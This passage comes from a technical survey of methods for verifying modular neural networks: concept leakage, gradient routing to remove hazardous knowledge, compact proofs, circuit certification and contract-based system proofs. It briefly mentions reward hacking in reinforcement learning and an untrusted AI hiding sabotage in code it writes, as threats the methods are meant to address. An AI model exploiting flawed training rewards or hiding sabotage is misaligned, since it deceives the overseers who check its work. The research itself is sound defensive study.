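First, the components together must nearly always agree with the original network close to its decision boundary, because overall accuracy can hide errors there. Close to this boundary, a small change to the input would change the predicted class. Second, the components must differ, since identical copies of the whole network would meet the first requirement. The overlap between two components is the number of units they share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. In the experiments, disagreement could be at most 10% and overlap at most 0.5, and each component had to leave out at least 30% of the original units.

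Their procedure, SAVED, has four stages:

1. Create a component for each class from the full network.
2. Generate inputs near the decision boundary. SAVED alters an input until the prediction changes, then repeatedly halves the distance between the two versions.
3. Train on-off switches that remove about half of each component's neurons or channels, without changing the remaining weights.
4. Recombine the components and check both requirements. SAVED measures disagreement on the 20% of inputs for which the original network's two highest scores are closest.

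The table shows results for BERT-small, a small language transformer. DBPedia-14 has 14 categories of text and AG News has four. Wanda is a standard method for removing weights.

| Task | Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Meets both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | SAVED | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| AG News | SAVED | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |
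| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.99 | No |

Wanda came closest to the original predictions when it removed single weights, but it kept almost the same units for every class. SAVED's result on DBPedia-14 is 6.4% after correction for sampling error, which is still below the limit. One of its 14 components differed from the original on 51% of boundary inputs, but the other components mostly compensated in the final prediction.

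Lee and colleagues also tested the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small on CIFAR-10 images. Both failed in every configuration. When their components were different enough, they disagreed with the original too often. The paper reports only whether these models passed or failed, without the figures it gives for BERT.

The paper's abstract concludes that language transformers largely preserve their decision boundaries, but this rests on one success in two tasks with one small model. The overlap of 0.36 is also close to the 0.33 expected for two random halves of a network, which share a quarter of its units and together use three-quarters. The components are distinct, but the overlap does not show that each contains the units specific to its class.

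SAVED works on networks after ordinary training, which does nothing to keep classes in separate units. Its failures on images therefore do not show that vision networks with modules designed beforehand would fail. Its success on DBPedia-14 also does not show that a designer's boundaries would hold, because SAVED can select any units for each class. Its components work in parallel, so the results do not show what one module passes to the next.

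### Concept leakage

Concept bottlenecks provide better evidence about signals between modules. The red-light module is a bottleneck with one concept, and the extra information it carries about pedestrians is concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it predict the label "male".

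Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with information theory. Let c be the true value of a concept, ĉ the module's output and y the correct final answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about y, and the mutual information I(c; y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once c is known. The concepts-task leakage score for one concept is

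CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y))/H(y))

Suppose red lights and pedestrians are each present half the time, independently of each other. The car should then brake in three-quarters of situations, and H(y) is about 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the light is red provides 0.31 bits about whether to brake. The module's output fully determines whether the car should brake, so it provides all 0.81 bits, and the score is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62. A second score, for interconcept leakage, measures how much more information the outputs for two concepts share than the true values do.

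A model can have perfect accuracy despite leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of three-dimensional shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the final task with perfect accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's accuracy remained perfect and the other's fell to about 33%. Training had given concept accuracy one-tenth as much weight in the model whose accuracy fell.

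Leakage also increased when the outputs could take finer values than the concept labels, and it usually increased when the final module was too simple for the task. Missing concepts made it worse in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A concept module can also base its output on the wrong evidence. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of bottleneck, five of which identified bird attributes with 95 or 96% accuracy. But by one common method of tracing a prediction back to the image, only 26 to 40% of the evidence for an attribute came from the part that showed it. In edited images where one attribute replaced another, the models recognised the new attribute only 28 to 34% of the time.

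### Blocking or containing leakage

The most direct remedy is a hard bottleneck, which passes on only zeros and ones. A soft bottleneck passes on numbers in between, or longer lists of numbers. In the driving example, rounding the output reduces the leakage score to zero, but it also limits the car to 75% accuracy, because when there is no red light, the second module has no information about whether there is a pedestrian. Rounding works best if the concept module learns from concept labels alone, because in joint training the module could use its single bit to encode "red light or pedestrian" instead of just "red light".

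Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard bottlenecks, but their accuracy varied widely:

| Image test | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. The soft bottlenecks must therefore get most of their accuracy from information that the concept labels do not contain. On CUB, where the concepts describe the classes well, the hard bottlenecks lost almost no accuracy.

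Giving concept accuracy more weight in training reduces leakage in soft bottlenecks but does not eliminate it, and too much weight harms performance on the final task. Concept embedding models, by contrast, represent each concept with a list of numbers. On CUB, their accuracy stayed about the same when researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts. Parisini and colleagues consider such models potentially unsuitable for high-risk uses.

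*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should contain leakage instead of eliminating it. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage often cannot be accurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and leaves each named concept in a separate component that people can correct. To encourage this, training also penalises the model for wrong answers when the named concepts are set to their true values.

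One of Espinosa Zarlenga's models had 22 named bird concepts and 500 unnamed signals. It was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and people could still improve its predictions by correcting concepts. It also used the concepts similarly to the leak-free model. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five signals it weighted most heavily matched the leak-free model's, compared with about 4.5 between two leak-free models with different random starting points.

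This argument is good if the goal is an accurate model that responds to corrections. It is weaker for formal verification, because a proof about the final module would have to cover every allowed value of the 500 unnamed signals. Like Steerling's residual, these signals keep the extra information in a known location but leave it unexplained.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing controls where learning takes place. During training, a computer calculates a gradient g for each parameter, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in that parameter. In the simplest form of gradient routing, each training example changes the parameter by

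−η × m × g

where η is a small step size. The mask m is 1 if the example may update the parameter and 0 if it may not. Ordinary training uses 1 everywhere.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, applying the masks to the outputs of neurons or layers. In one experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. The researchers routed digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the rest, and penalised large values. A separate decoder, later trained on the second half alone, could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This matters because, without routing, a network trained on one group of digits learns a code that also works well for the other.

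Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model on children's stories and routed words from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons. When they labelled only some of these stories, deleting the neurons removed more of the topic than excluding the labelled stories from training did. They attribute this to "absorption", in which extra neurons that have become useful for a topic also help with unlabelled stories about it, leaving less for the rest of the network to learn. However, the model became worse at other stories.

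A test on a model with 700 million parameters had a similar drawback. Deleting the part assigned to virology initially increased the error on ordinary text slightly more than on virology text. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on ordinary text and two virology examples. Afterward, its error was still 0.18 above the original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

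### Larger models with removable modules

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, apply the masks directly to parameters, as in the formula above. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, routed biology articles to a small part of it, and then deleted that part. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain normal performance on biology, the same amount as a model that had never seen articles on biology and related subjects. A model given a standard unlearning method after training needed only 13 million. Routing slowed general learning by about 6%. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less information leaked outside the assigned part in larger models.

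*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that adds a small module for each specialised subject to every feed-forward block of a transformer. Virology text, for example, activates and updates the virology modules, which a developer can later switch off for users who should not have that knowledge. A single training run produces several versions of the model.

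Roland and colleagues score each version by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same error. In a test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the subjects it kept, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately without the unwanted subjects. On one removed subject, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separate models scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because general knowledge of stories still helps with an unfamiliar subject, and switching off a module removes only what is specific to its subject.

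The separation is also deliberately partial. In a larger test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, about half of the specialised batches also updated the shared parameters, so the modules may not contain everything the model learned from those batches. Even so, removing a module worked about as well as leaving out the data, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues tested whether retraining on about 500,000 tokens could restore a removed subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, describes the results as preliminary and has not used GRAM in its production models.

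Gradient routing can also separate behaviours. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores its behaviour. The method sometimes fails to remove the hacking, according to the paper.

In all of these methods, the designer chooses which examples update a module, but training determines the function the module learns. A virology module has no specification for its output, so routing alone gives a verifier nothing to prove.

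### Whether experts specialise by meaning

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This divides the model's structure, but developers usually train the router to reduce prediction error, which puts no particular pressure on it to group tokens by subjects that people would recognise. An auditor who calls one network "the chemistry expert" needs more evidence than its activity on some chemistry text.

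Experts can specialise by meaning when designers use labels to direct training. Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent with two experts, one for reaching diamonds and one for reaching ghosts, and routed each labelled episode to the matching expert. Using only the diamond expert then steered the agent towards diamonds, even when just 1% of the squares it could reach had visible labels.

Assigning labelled data to separate experts does not always confine a capability to the intended expert. In the experiment with forest stories, Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which gives each type of data its own expert. Unless they labelled every forest story, removing the forest expert made the model better at forest stories. The other expert had learned from far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories.

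*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into chosen experts. Training on hazardous text updates only those experts and the router. Training on general text then updates the other experts while the chosen ones are switched off, so that the hazardous knowledge already in the other experts fades. This second step would be unnecessary if ordinary training had already confined that knowledge to a few experts.

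### Testing a boundary

An auditor can start with ablation, which means switching a module off and measuring what the network can no longer do. In the driving example, replacing the module's output with 0 would stop the car from braking for pedestrians as well as red lights, which would expose the module's second function. But ablation can disrupt unrelated abilities, as in the virology experiment, so the auditor should then retrain the network briefly and see what recovers. The best comparison is a network that never learned the ability.

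Another test is to replace the module with one that meets the same specification but was trained separately. If the rest of the network relies only on the specified signal, it should work about as well as before. Replacing predicted concepts with true ones is a version of this test, since the true values are what a perfect module would output. Parisini and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy as reliable evidence of leakage in ordinary concept bottlenecks, but warn that leakage can also occur without a drop. Concept embedding models often pass because their training includes such replacements.

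An auditor can also look for unintended information directly by training a separate model to predict it from the interface signals, as the digit experiment did with its decoder. If one decoder fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the choice of classifier affects how stable such measurements are.

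The auditor should test signals together as well as separately. Suppose two outputs each contain a random extra bit, and the bits match only when a pedestrian is present. Comparing the bits shows whether there is a pedestrian, though neither bit does so alone. If pedestrians are present half the time, the bits are independent, so neither of Parisini and colleagues' scores would detect the extra bits.

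*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another check, measuring accuracy with shuffled concepts. A model that relies only on the concepts' meaning should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten equally common classes. In the paper's tests, one model with continuous concept values leaked strongly.

A low leakage score can also mean that the network bypasses the interface. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model had a concepts-task leakage score of 0.0017 because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. An auditor can detect this by changing the concept values and checking whether the prediction changes.

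## Using an understanding of a module to shorten its proof

What an auditor learns about a module can make its proof much shorter, though an audit alone proves nothing. The tidy network from the first section, for example, returns the larger of two inputs. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 63, a computer can prove this by running the network on all 4,096 pairs. Someone who has noticed that two of the neurons always add up to x₂ needs to check only two cases, one where x₁ is larger and one where it is not. The same argument covers inputs up to a million.

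The verifiers described earlier also handle many inputs at once, by computing one set of bounds for a whole region. But they apply the same general rules to every network, so they cannot use the fact that a particular module copies, sorts or adds. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) presents a way to use such facts. A compact proof shows that a given model answers correctly on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. This is weaker than proving that a specification holds for every input, but it covers the whole input set rather than small regions around chosen examples.

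### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no feed-forward neurons. On average, the models are right 99.92% of the time. Proving this by brute force requires running each model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, which takes roughly 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations per model. This was not feasible for sequences longer than four numbers.

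The weights turned out to have a simple explanation. The head gives each number a score that rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1 and hardly depends on anything else. After softmax, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention weight as a number one smaller. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their attention weights. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are all 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention weight. If the other three are all 35, it gets more than 99%.

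This structure lets one check cover many sequences. Consider the sequence 50, 30, 40, 20. For any wrong answer, let D be its score minus the correct answer's score, multiplied by the softmax total, which is always positive. The model is right if D is negative for every wrong answer. If the order of the numbers makes no difference, D is a sum with one term for each number, and only the last number affects the other terms. Keeping the 50 and the 20 fixed gives

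D(50, 30, 40, 20) = ½ D(50, 30, 30, 20) + ½ D(50, 40, 40, 20)

If the model is correct on both sequences with a repeated number, the two terms on the right-hand side are negative, so the model must also be correct on the original sequence.

The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose these. In the real models the order has a slight effect, so Gross and colleagues assume the least favourable order. The proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%, averaged over the models.

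### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Most of them avoid checking every combination of three numbers by handling parts of the calculation separately and assuming the worst about each. For instance, they group all numbers well below the largest, because the head gives these so little weight that assuming the worst about them barely weakens the result.

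Elsewhere, assuming the worst can ruin the bound. Suppose a calculation adds two terms that both depend on a number y, which is either 1 or 2:

| | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | at least −10 | 10 to 11 |
| y = 2 | at least 0 | 0 to 1 |

The sum can never be negative, but adding the lowest value of each column gives −10 because it combines y = 1 in one term with y = 2 in the other. Interval bounds were loose for the same reason. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the second term's average for each y, here 10.5 or 0.5, into the first term. The lowest values of the two terms are then 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0, the exact bound. They knew where to do this because they had worked out which terms hardly vary.

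The next table gives the average results for the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The bound also indicates how accurate the explanation is. Gross and colleagues explain the attention scores as varying only with the size of the number. In models that fit this explanation more closely, proofs of the same length tended to give better bounds. The part they understood least still took a lot of computation to verify. They could see that the head copies numbers, but without a short account of how its matrices do this, they had to multiply the matrices out in full.

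In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these criteria into account. Jaburi has also worked on compact proofs.

### Structureless error

No explanation fits a trained network exactly. Gross and colleagues call the leftover errors structureless when no one has found a pattern in them, and regard these structureless errors as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

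The attention scores in the models come from a product of four matrices. In the finished product, the pattern in the explanation is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so it seems safe to ignore the rest. But computing the product takes many operations, so a shorter proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification leaves a small remainder, and since nobody knows how the four remainders interact, the proof has to allow for the worst combination. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

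Random errors mostly cancel, but a worst-case bound must also cover the case where they all have the same sign. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total is typically about 10 away from zero, but it can be as far as 100. These models have only one layer. In a deeper network, later layers can magnify the bound further.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest estimating the typical error instead, though the result would no longer be a proof. A designer could also try to leave less noise in the module. In the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, for example, a missing connection contributes no error.

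### Compact proofs for other networks

The original models had no ReLU neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one-layer transformers that do. Their main model has 512 of these neurons and adds numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier researchers had worked out what enters and leaves the ReLU layer, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral:

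∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, k is one of a few frequencies, and φ runs from −π to π. The result is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve, so a standard error bound for such approximations also bounds the layer's error. Computing this bound takes time proportional to the number of parameters and doesn't require trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues count a bound as meaningful if it limits the relative error to less than 100%, which is a lenient standard.

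Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations, and so 14,400 pairs. According to their explanation, the networks are nearly symmetric, so that rearranging an input rearranges the output to match. They use this in three steps:

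1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, the correct answer leads by the same amount for every pair, and a single run is enough to find this lead.
2. Calculate how much the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones.
3. Count the pairs for which the difference is too small to overturn the lead. If the lead is 5 and the difference can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right.

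This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and the advantage should grow with the number of permutations. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but proved nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation in ways they had not noticed.

They also tested an explanation that other researchers had proposed for the same task. The proof based on it gave a bound of 0% for every network, although earlier experiments on the networks' internals had seemed to support the explanation. A failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because whoever turned the explanation into a proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

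In all of these studies, people had to write a new proof for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how software could construct the proof instead. It starts from a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the values in many layers of a model as combinations of one shared set of features. If e is the error of this description at one layer, the error at the next is at most

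K × e + t

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant and t is the new error that the layer adds. Because the constants multiply from layer to layer, the bound can grow very quickly. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof keeps only the strongest one. As with unstable neurons, training with the proof in mind helps. Penalizing the weaker features' effects while training the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's average share of the effect on a neuron from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the model almost as accurately.

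### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Circuit discovery produces explanations automatically, but Drori's experiments showed that a circuit can reproduce a model's answers without reflecting how the model works. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a region. For a network f, a circuit C and a set of inputs Z, they require

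‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for all z in Z

where f_C is the network with everything outside the circuit fixed at constant values. They place the network and the circuit side by side with a shared input, much like the two copies of the bank's network, and α,β-CROWN bounds the difference. The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It makes a removal permanent only if the verifier can still prove agreement.

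They compared this with a version that checks agreement only on sample images. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other networks. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs, and TaxiNet contains camera images for guiding a taxiing aircraft.

| Image test | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time per proved circuit |
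|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold throughout the region, because the search accepts only circuits that do. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but each took minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second.

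The result also depends on which values replace the parts outside the circuit, a step known as patching. Hadad and colleagues let these parts take any values they could have for inputs in the region, rather than setting them to zeros or averages, and prove that the circuit still gives nearly the same output. Only 38 to 58% of the circuits found with zeros met this standard, and only 33 to 63% of those found with averages.

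Their third guarantee concerns size. Removing components one at a time can stop even when several could still be removed together. Suppose a circuit combines three components with exclusive-or. One computes x₂ and the other two both compute x₁, so the copies of x₁ cancel and the output is x₂. Removing any single component gives the wrong output, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with one component. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions under which the input and patching guarantees together ensure this. A slower method calculates a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit, and in some runs the one-at-a-time search reached that limit.

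Once an engineer has such a circuit, any property it satisfies with a margin of more than δ also holds for the full network in that region. This could save work if the engineer has many properties to check, but not if there is only one, because the proof of agreement already requires a verifier to analyse the full network.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) covers larger models, including GPT-2, and gives a different guarantee, that limited changes to the examples would not change the circuit. It repeats the search on many random subsets of the data and keeps statistically stable components. This makes circuits more reliable but does not prove that they match the model on new inputs.

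*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verifiers to parts of language models. Researchers often explain a language model by training a more readable network to imitate one of its layers. Ladner and Althoff subtract the imitation's output from the original's and bound the largest difference when synonyms replace words in the text. In GPT-2, the difference was substantial at every layer and grew in later ones. Direct searches for inputs that produce large differences also found larger ones in later layers, so loose bounds do not fully explain the increase.

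Training one imitation with the verifier's bounds reduced its proved gap by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably remained among the strongest after synonym changes. GPT-2's own sensitivity to synonyms may partly explain this, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. The proofs also do not cover every combination of synonyms, because the regions for each layer come from sampled sentences.

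### Replacing a module with code

Someone who fully understands a module can write it as an ordinary program, discard the network and verify the program. Flint wanted something similar for the hypothetical sorting network in the first section. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, automated the extraction for very small networks. Their method, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each item to the next. It has four steps:

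1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights while preserving what it computes.
3. Find the bits or whole numbers behind the hidden states. If a state takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Search for short formulas that describe how these numbers change, and put the formulas into a Python program.

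One network learned to add binary numbers. Its hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS converted into two bits, one for the output digit and one for the carry. The extracted program adds numbers the way children learn to at school. Michaud and colleagues translated it by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it correctly adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers. Checking each of the roughly one million pairs would also have worked, but the reasoning about carries does not depend on the number of digits.

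MIPS was tested on 62 tasks with lists of numbers, all of which recurrent networks had learned perfectly. It solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 by writing code from examples, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Language models have improved so much since then that this comparison is out of date.

The failures are more informative. MIPS struggled when noise blurred the whole numbers a network stored, or when the network stored information as continuous quantities. It could not extract a program for finding the largest number seen so far, even though a network had learned the task with a single number as its hidden state.

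Extracted code can also be hard to read. Without the simplification step, MIPS produced a program for adding the last five numbers that updates its variables with formulas such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. With that step, the program stores the five numbers and adds them.

### Writing the system as code from the start

In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon propose avoiding large networks altogether. Language models would write an AI system as ordinary code, adding each feature through a pull request, a proposed change that people and software review before it is accepted. Small neural networks would handle narrow tasks that are hard to program, such as recognising shapes. Segerie and Gédéon want code that people can read, but they do not require proofs about it.

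Their prototype recognises a class of flowers, mostly daisies. Separate networks, each with fewer than 1,000 parameters, detect petals, discs, leaves and stems, and even smaller networks combine the results. The system was 76% accurate on a test where guessing would score 50%, while a single conventional network of about 1,000 parameters scored 92%. When the researchers replaced the petal detector with one they had trained separately, accuracy did not noticeably drop. This replacement test, described in the previous section, is good evidence that the detector's role stayed within its boundary, at least in this small system.

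The main objection is that a capable system might need too much code for anyone to understand. Segerie and Gédéon point to the chess program Stockfish, which gained more than 700 rating points before it adopted neural networks in 2020, while staying at about 14,000 lines. But chess has exact rules, and a general system may need far more code. For comparison, they put macOS at 100 million lines and calculate that a person who learned one ten-line concept every minute, without stopping, would need about 20 years to learn it all. They concede that "the code might be huge" and would use AI to help check it.

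A commenter raised a further problem, citing the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. The commenter argued that if an untrusted AI writes the code, reviewers can rule out hidden sabotage only by ruling out every bug. That might be possible if the AI must follow strict coding rules, like those NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory sets for C.

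## Combining proofs about modules into a proof about the system

Suppose a network steers a car, and a verifier has proved a property of the network. Whether the car stays on the road also depends on its sensors, the software around the network and the wind. To prove a property of the car, an engineer has to connect the network's specification to statements about these other factors, usually through contracts.

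### Contracts

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a module's inputs and G is a guarantee about its outputs. A module satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does. If an input violates A, the contract allows any output.

When one module feeds another, the sender's guarantee must imply the receiver's assumption. *Pacti* (2023), which describes software for combining contracts, gives an example in which component M turns a number i into a number o, and component M′ turns o into a number p.

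| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| M | i ≤ 2 | o ≤ i |
| M′ | o ≤ 1 | p ≤ o |

If i is 2, M may output 2, which is more than M′ accepts. But if the engineer only allows i ≤ 1, then o is at most 1 and both assumptions hold. The pair then has its own contract, which assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees p ≤ i. People who use the pair can ignore the internal signal o, because it does not appear in this contract. According to *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), eliminating internal signals in this way is the basic computation behind operations on contracts.

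One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For example, a new version of M that accepts i ≤ 5 and guarantees o ≤ i − 1 can replace the old one, and the proof about the pair still holds.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines the composition of several contracts as the strongest contract that a system satisfies when each component meets its own. It is the strongest only given those component contracts, so a proof built from them cannot use a fact about a module that the module's contract leaves out, even if the fact is true.

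The rule for modules in series is not enough when signals travel in a loop. Suppose two modules copy their inputs, and each has the contract "if the input is at most 1, the output is at most 1". If an engineer connects them in a circle with no delay, both signals could be 5, and each module would still be copying its input correctly. Using the contracts to prove that both signals are at most 1 would be circular, because each module's assumption relies on the other's guarantee. Pacti's algorithm checks for such cycles and can reject the contracts as not composable.

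A delay and a known starting point solve the problem. If each module outputs the value it received one step earlier, and both signals start at 0, then signals that are at most 1 now will be at most 1 at the next step. By induction, they never exceed 1. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts of this kind, in which at every time step a component may assume A and must guarantee G. The proof needs an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after each step.

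### Proving a system safe for every suitable network

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, apply these ideas to machines with a neural network as their controller. They write the complete system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, and W is a model of the physical world. Let Φ be the safety property of the whole system and ψ the specification of the network. Their tool, Vehicle, helps engineers prove two statements:

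ψ(N)

for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))

The real system is safe if its network N satisfies a property ψ and the system would be safe with any function f that satisfies ψ in place of N. A neural network verifier proves the first statement, ψ(N), as in the earlier section on single modules. People prove the second, about every f, in an interactive theorem prover, which checks each step of a proof that someone has written. The second proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so engineers who retrain the network only have to prove ψ(N) again.

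An earlier project by Samuel Teuber and colleagues joined these two kinds of proof by hand, on paper. With Vehicle, an engineer writes ψ once, and the software translates it for training, the verifier and the theorem prover. This reduces the risk that the two proofs use slightly different specifications.

### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, introduced the tool with a classic problem about a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. The car's position is its sideways distance from the middle of the road, so it must stay between −3 and 3. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. A network c receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. Its specification ψ is

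|c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25 whenever |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25

The expression 2x₀ − x₁ gives the position where the car would appear next if it moved by the same amount again. The network therefore has to cancel this predicted position to within 1.25.

At each step, the car moves by its velocity plus the wind speed. The bound on its next position follows in three steps:

1. Let p₀ be the current position and p₁ the previous one. The last move was p₀ − p₁, which equals the velocity plus the wind speed at that time.
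2. The network now adds c(x₀, x₁) to the velocity, and the wind speed changes by some amount s. The next move is therefore (p₀ − p₁) + c(x₀, x₁) + s, and the next position is 2p₀ − p₁ + c(x₀, x₁) + s.
3. Let e₀ and e₁ be the sensor errors, so that p₀ = x₀ − e₀ and p₁ = x₁ − e₁. Substituting these gives

next position = [c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁] + s − 2e₀ + e₁

The specification limits the part in brackets to less than 1.25. The change in the wind adds at most 1, the current sensor error at most 0.5 because it counts twice, and the previous error at most 0.25. The next position is therefore less than

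1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3

metres from the middle, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is within 0.25 of this position, and so within 3.25. This is exactly what the specification assumes about its inputs, so the same argument applies at the next step.

The induction also needs a starting point. The car begins in the middle of the road with no wind, no sideways velocity and a reading of 0. After one step, the wind has moved the car by at most 1, and the new reading is at most 1.25. Both readings are within 3.25, so by induction the car never leaves the road.

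The engineer can also use this calculation before training anything, to work out how accurate the network must be. The wind and the sensor use up 1.75 of the 3 metres, which leaves 1.25 for the network's errors. If the manufacturer switched to a cheaper sensor with an error of up to 0.35, the wind and the sensor would use 2.05 metres, and the network would have to be accurate to within 0.95 for readings up to 3.35.

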